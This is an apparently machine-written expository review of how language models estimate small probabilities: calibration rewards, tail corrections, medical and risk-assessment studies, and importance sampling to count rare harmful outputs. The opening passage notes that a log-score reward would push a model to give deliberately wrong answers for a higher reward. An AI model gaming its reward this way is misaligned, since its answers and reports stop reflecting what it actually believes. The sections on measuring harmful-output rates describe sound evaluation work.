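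The log score would break this second property. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn a reward of zero, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would earn a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A scoring rule with a limited penalty avoids this if the reward for correctness is large enough.

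Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. With RLCR, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when it was rewarded only for correctness, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On mathematics, RLCR lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness, had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. Much of the improvement on familiar questions was therefore possible without changing the reward.

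On six other sets of questions, the average calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.24 with that classifier, 0.40 for the base model and 0.46 after training for correctness alone. RLCR generalized best, but its error was still large. These experiments measured the model's confidence in its own answers, which were wrong more than a third of the time on HotpotQA. But on a yes-or-no question about a rare event, the model would have to distinguish 99% confidence in a "no" from 99.9%. The Brier term adds less than 0.0001 to the reward for getting this right.

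### The data a tail correction needs

Correcting low forecasts requires data in which enough of the forecast events happened. To estimate how often events forecast at 1% occur, with a 95% confidence interval from about half to double the estimate, an analyst needs roughly eight occurrences, or 800 independent questions. At 0.1%, the analyst needs 8,000 questions, more than Turtel and colleagues' entire training set. Even with that many, wrongly recorded outcomes could account for most of the apparent occurrences.

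Simulated worlds provide this evidence with much less work. A thousand replays of one situation contain about ten occurrences of a 1% event, enough to estimate its probability with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and nobody has to look up what happened. Simulations would also give a steadier training signal. With one real outcome per question, a 1% event fails to happen 99 times in 100, and each time the lowest answer gets the highest reward. If the reward used the frequency across replays, the best answer would be close to 1% every time. Lee and colleagues suggest training on simulations as future work. A developer who tries it with a log score should not treat events that never occurred in the replays as impossible, or the model will learn to give them a probability of zero.

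The choice of questions matters as much as their number. The data used to fit a correction should include every question on which the model gave a low probability, as the full set of 3,000 does. The 940 rare-event questions about simulated cities would be a poor basis on their own, because all the events are rare and lowering every forecast would improve the fit.

The analyst should also collect forecasts the way users will obtain them. In the same simulations, changing the number of questions per prompt halved the average overestimate for rare events, so a correction fitted to prompts with 50 questions would be too weak for a user who asks one. The analyst should likewise average as many runs as users will. Half of the AIA correction's gain disappeared between one set of real questions and another, so a developer who fits a correction to simulated cities should expect it to help less with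 banks or epidemics.

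## What the errors do to risk assessments

A risk assessor compares a probability with a threshold for action or combines it with other probabilities. In either case, an error too small to noticeably affect a Brier score can change the conclusion.

### Thresholds for acting

Suppose a harm would cost 1,000 times as much as a precaution that fully prevents it. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm is above 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If a model never gives a probability below 1%, its estimates will always favor the precaution, so they can't affect the decision.

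An error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the 0.1% threshold, above which the precaution is worth taking. If a model gives 5% for a 1% risk, the decision stays the same because both figures are above the threshold. If it gives 0.2% for a 0.05% risk, the relative error is smaller, but people take a precaution that isn't worth its cost. Over-extreme probabilities cause the opposite mistake. If the model gives 0.05% for a 1% risk, people skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of ten times its cost.

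A missed hazard can cause a far greater loss than a wasted precaution, but wasted precautions may be much more common. In an example with 1,000 situations, 990 carry a risk of 0.01% and ten carry a risk of 2%. The table gives losses as multiples of the loss from taking one precaution.

| Probabilities used | Precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 10 | 99 | 109 |
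| 1% everywhere | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% everywhere | 0 | 299 | 299 |

In this example, overstating the risks causes a greater loss than understating them. If the ten dangerous situations carried a risk of 20%, understating would cause a loss of 2,099 and be the worse mistake.

### Chains and lists of risks

Risk models often break a harm into steps that must all happen. Suppose an accident requires three failures, each with a 2% chance given the ones before it. The joint probability is 0.0008%, or 1 in 125,000. If a language model overestimates each chance fourfold, at 8%, the product is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 64 times too high.

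Whether breaking a harm into steps improves a model's estimate depends on the form of its error. An accident that requires three steps, each with a 2% chance given the earlier ones, has a probability of 0.0008%. A model that is accurate above 1% but never goes below it would estimate 1% for the whole accident, which is 1,250 times too high, but its 2% estimates for the steps would be correct and would multiply to the right answer. A model with a log-odds slope of 0.6 would estimate about 0.09% for the whole accident, and its estimates for the steps would multiply to about 0.07%. Both are roughly 100 times too high, so splitting the question barely reduces the error.

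Errors also build up when any one of many risks would be enough to cause harm. Fifty independent risks of 0.1% each give a 4.9% chance that at least one occurs. If a model's estimate for each risk is 1%, the calculated chance rises to 39.5%.

Understated probabilities also distort combined estimates. If three independent safeguards each fail 2% of the time and a model's estimate for each is 0.5%, the calculated chance that all three fail is 1/64 of the true value. If fifty independent risks of 1% are each estimated at 0.05%, the calculated chance that at least one occurs is 2.5% instead of 39.5%. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but when one model supplies every estimate, its errors may all run in the same direction.

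### Disease probabilities before and after a test

Doctors need to estimate how likely a disease is before a test and revise the estimate afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians on five short cases with reference probabilities from earlier research. GPT-4 was given each case 100 times. The table shows median answers for the three cases involving rare conditions.

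| Case | Reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| After a positive test | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| After a negative test | under 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischemia, before test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| After a positive test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| After a negative test | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
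| After a positive test | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| After a negative test | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% |

None of GPT-4's medians in the five cases fell below the reference range. The median of 1% for breast cancer may be a misprint for 2%, since the published table puts the middle half of the answers at exactly 2%. GPT-4 was usually closer to the truth than the clinicians, but it was less accurate on the urinary case, both before the test and after a positive result. The patient in that case had bacteria in his urine but no infection, and the question's wording suggested an infection. Rodman and colleagues think this wording influenced the model's estimates.

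The errors had different sources. For cardiac ischemia, GPT-4's starting estimate was right, but it treated a positive test as raising the odds about 70-fold, when the midpoints of the reference ranges imply less than threefold. For breast cancer, it started too high and raised the odds by too little, and the two errors cancelled, so a doctor who checked only the final 8% would have missed both. In the fifth case, which supplied the figures for a calculation, GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 2%, while the clinicians' median estimate was 95%.

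Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same five cases to OpenAI's o1-preview. Its probability estimates were similar to GPT-4's, though they were closer to the reference range on the cardiac test. But on 70 difficult published cases, o1-preview gave the right diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Better diagnosis didn't bring much better probability estimates, at least between these two models, which are both now old.

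### Ultra-rare diseases

Models can also give rare diseases too little weight when choosing among thousands of possibilities. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the recorded findings of 2,000 patients and asked for each patient's five most likely diagnoses. For ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, eight small models ranked the right disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. Three configurations of the much larger DeepSeek-V4 did so in 16% to 22% of cases, compared with 40% to 50% for less rare diseases. The models' stated confidence on ultra-rare cases was far too high.

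However, these results group patients by the disease they turned out to have, which would make even a perfectly calibrated doctor look overconfident. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, and one is 100 times as common as the other. The doctor should give the common disease a probability of about 99%, and will then be confidently wrong about every such patient who has the rare one.

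The same problem affects a result in *MoBayes* (2026). GPT-5.4 acting alone as the doctor did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones, while a system that combined a smaller model with a table of symptoms did about equally well on both. *MoBayes* attributes GPT-5.4's gap to how often diseases appear in medical text. But the symptom table doesn't account for how common each disease is, and a doctor who ignored this in an ordinary clinic would suggest rare diseases too often.

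Rescaling can't fix the small models in Jiang's study, whatever causes their errors. If a model ranks the right disease first in 4.6% of cases and a clinic accepts only the most confident tenth of its answers, at most 46% of the accepted answers can be right.

### When the right answer is missing

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replacing the right answer to each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose this option in only 16% to 38% of cases. GPT-5 chose it in 19%, and gave a wrong answer with high confidence in another 19%. A small Llama 3 model gave confident wrong answers in about 80% of cases.

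The option was misleading because the question still contained all the clinical information and only the correct answer was missing. A model could reasonably reject the option, but it should then have reported low confidence in the remaining ones. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while the Llama model's rose from 91% to 97%.

In another test, the researchers added warnings that details might be missing, and criticized the models for staying confident. This criticism seems unfair because the questions themselves had not changed and the models answered them about as accurately as before. Lower confidence would therefore have made GPT-5, which was already slightly underconfident, less well calibrated.

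A newer model also did poorly when the right answer was missing from the options. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave GPT-6 Sol 70 patient descriptions, each with a list of 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. In the 52 cases where the list included the right diagnosis, GPT-6 Sol gave 23 answers a probability of at least 90%, and all 23 were right, though this is still compatible with an error rate of up to 12%. In the other 18 cases, every listed diagnosis was wrong, but GPT-6 Sol never chose "None of the above" when the researchers added it to the lists.

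Over-extreme confidence can seriously mislead a risk assessment by hiding a hazard that isn't on the list of causes. An engineer who asks a model to divide 100% among five possible causes of a fault gives every other cause a probability of zero. Adding "other" to the list is sensible, but these results suggest that models may give it too little probability.

Good calibration on one medical task may not carry over to another. Madrid-García and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When Jev gave an exam answer a probability of at least 90%, it was right 98.5% of the time. On patient descriptions, it was right in 11 of 13 such cases.

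### Explaining a risk in words

A language model can distort a correct probability when putting it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models 100 numerical risk estimates at a time, such as predictions of a flood, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They compared the choices with the ranges experts assign to these phrases. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, and those of most other models by 24 to 41 points. The models tended to overstate the likelihood, though in GPT-5.4 this bias was only about one point. Stating the most likely value in the prompt did not help, so the errors came from choosing the phrase.

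The lowest risk in the experiment was 5%, so the experiment doesn't show how models describe rarer events. The phrases would also limit how precisely models could describe them. On the scale used by the UN's climate panel, "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything below 1%, so a patient who reads it can't tell whether a risk is 0.5% or 0.005%.

### Models as expert risk estimators

A large risk assessment can need hundreds of estimates for which nobody has good data. One traditional way to get them is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' views, and revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a model, each playing a different specialist.

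As a check, the panels predicted how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But the ranges that the panelists considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

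These are good results for ordinary success rates, but an error of five percentage points is 50 times as large as a 0.1% risk. In two of the benchmarks, each success rate is based on 40 tasks, so the lowest possible rate above zero is 2.5%.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the panels with human experts. One comparison used *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which cybersecurity specialists estimated the chance that a criminal group with AI help would successfully develop and deploy malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. But all the estimates were between about 27% and 82%, so the comparison did not test agreement at extreme probabilities. Agreement there would also be weak evidence of accuracy, because experts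 can make the same errors as models. In Rodman's study, GPT-4 and the clinicians both put the chance of a urinary infection after a negative test at 5%, which was at least 50 times too high.

Several experts simulated by the same model provide little independent evidence. In a study of ransomware risks, different specialists played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 points after reading the summary. The same specialist played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. If a model tends to overstate small risks, all five of its experts will probably overstate them, and the errors will multiply along a chain of steps.

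The ransomware study also produced a mistake that better calibration would not have prevented. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. When asked for the payment, most of the simulated experts started from the product of these figures, $165,000. A risk model that multiplied their answer by the chance of payment would count the 30% twice. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning, and a clearer question largely removed it.

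Researchers already use language models' estimates to model AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes experiments in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played cybersecurity experts, as a way to produce the thousands of values the paper's risk models need. One human expert reviewed Claude's estimates of how much AI would help attackers and looked for implausible ones. A reviewer might notice an estimate of 80% where 5% was right, but is unlikely to notice 2% where 0.5% was right.

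*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists four tests of the estimator: whether it recognizes hard tasks, whether its risk estimates rise with AI capability, whether they respond sensibly to stronger attackers or defenses, and how they compare with those of human groups. An estimator that overstated every small risk tenfold could pass the first three tests, and the fourth only compares it with people who may share its bias. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that forecasting benchmarks don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. The low probabilities in these risk models therefore have little evidence to support them except that experts find them plausible.

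### Measuring a model's own rare failures

Testers can measure some small probabilities directly, without relying on a model's own estimate. For example, they can submit the same request to a model many times and count how often the answer is harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, five models gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 17% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 99.5% of them.

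Counting is slow when failures are rare, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weighted each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

estimate = average of (harmful × probability under original ÷ probability under altered version)

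Here, "harmful" is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered version as under the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting would.

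The method measures the failure rate for one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift this rate by several orders of magnitude, so a tester needs many wordings to estimate how often a model will fail in use. An automated judge decides which answers count as harmful. When real failures are very rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them, just as wrongly recorded outcomes can outnumber rare events in forecasting.

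Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated even rarer events, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. They worked with very small models and a simpler kind of event, the model choosing one particular token for a random input. They also proposed a scoring rule that takes account of the costs of different mistakes. In the notation used earlier for training rewards, its weight at a forecast f is

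w(f) = 1/(f + ε)^α

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite for a forecast of zero, and α sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates. If ε is negligible, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate receive the same penalty when α is 1.5, but the underestimate's penalty is almost five times as large when α is 2. A method that tended to overestimate the probability of rare events did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, while a less biased method usually did better when the two errors were penalized about equally. An assessor should therefore decide how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm before comparing estimates.

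Assessors cannot sample a bank's failure or a new pandemic in this way, so they still depend on historical rates, simulations and judgment, including estimates from language models.

### Ranking risks

Miscalibrated probabilities can still rank risks correctly. A correction that stretches or shifts log odds doesn't change the ranking. An inspector with time for 100 of 10,000 buildings can therefore start with the highest-scoring buildings, even if every score is ten times too high. In the census experiments, the base and tuned versions of one model ranked people about equally well despite very different calibration errors.

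The medical evidence on how well language models rank patients by risk is mixed. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports that GPT models ranked brain hemorrhage patients about as well as an established clinical score. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, models trained on local patient records ranked patients clearly better than the GPT models tested, which included GPT-3.5. A hospital with enough records may therefore get better rankings from a model trained on them.

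Ranking risks by a model's probabilities is safest when the risks are of the same kind. In the simulated strategy game, models gave much higher probabilities to some types of rare event than to others that were about equally rare, so a single ranking of them all would have been misleading.

Miscalibration at extreme probabilities also makes rankings by expected loss unreliable. Suppose one risk has a 0.1% chance of costing $100 million and another has a 10% chance of costing $2 million. The expected losses are $100,000 and $200,000, so the second deserves more attention. A model whose log-odds are 0.6 times the true log-odds would give probabilities of 1.6% and 21%. The expected losses would then appear to be $1.6 million and $420,000, which reverses the order.

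A similar limit applies when an assessor asks about the same risk with and without a safeguard. If the safeguard cuts the true risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, the same model's estimate would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. The estimates would correctly show that the safeguard helps, but would overstate the absolute reduction in risk about eightfold.
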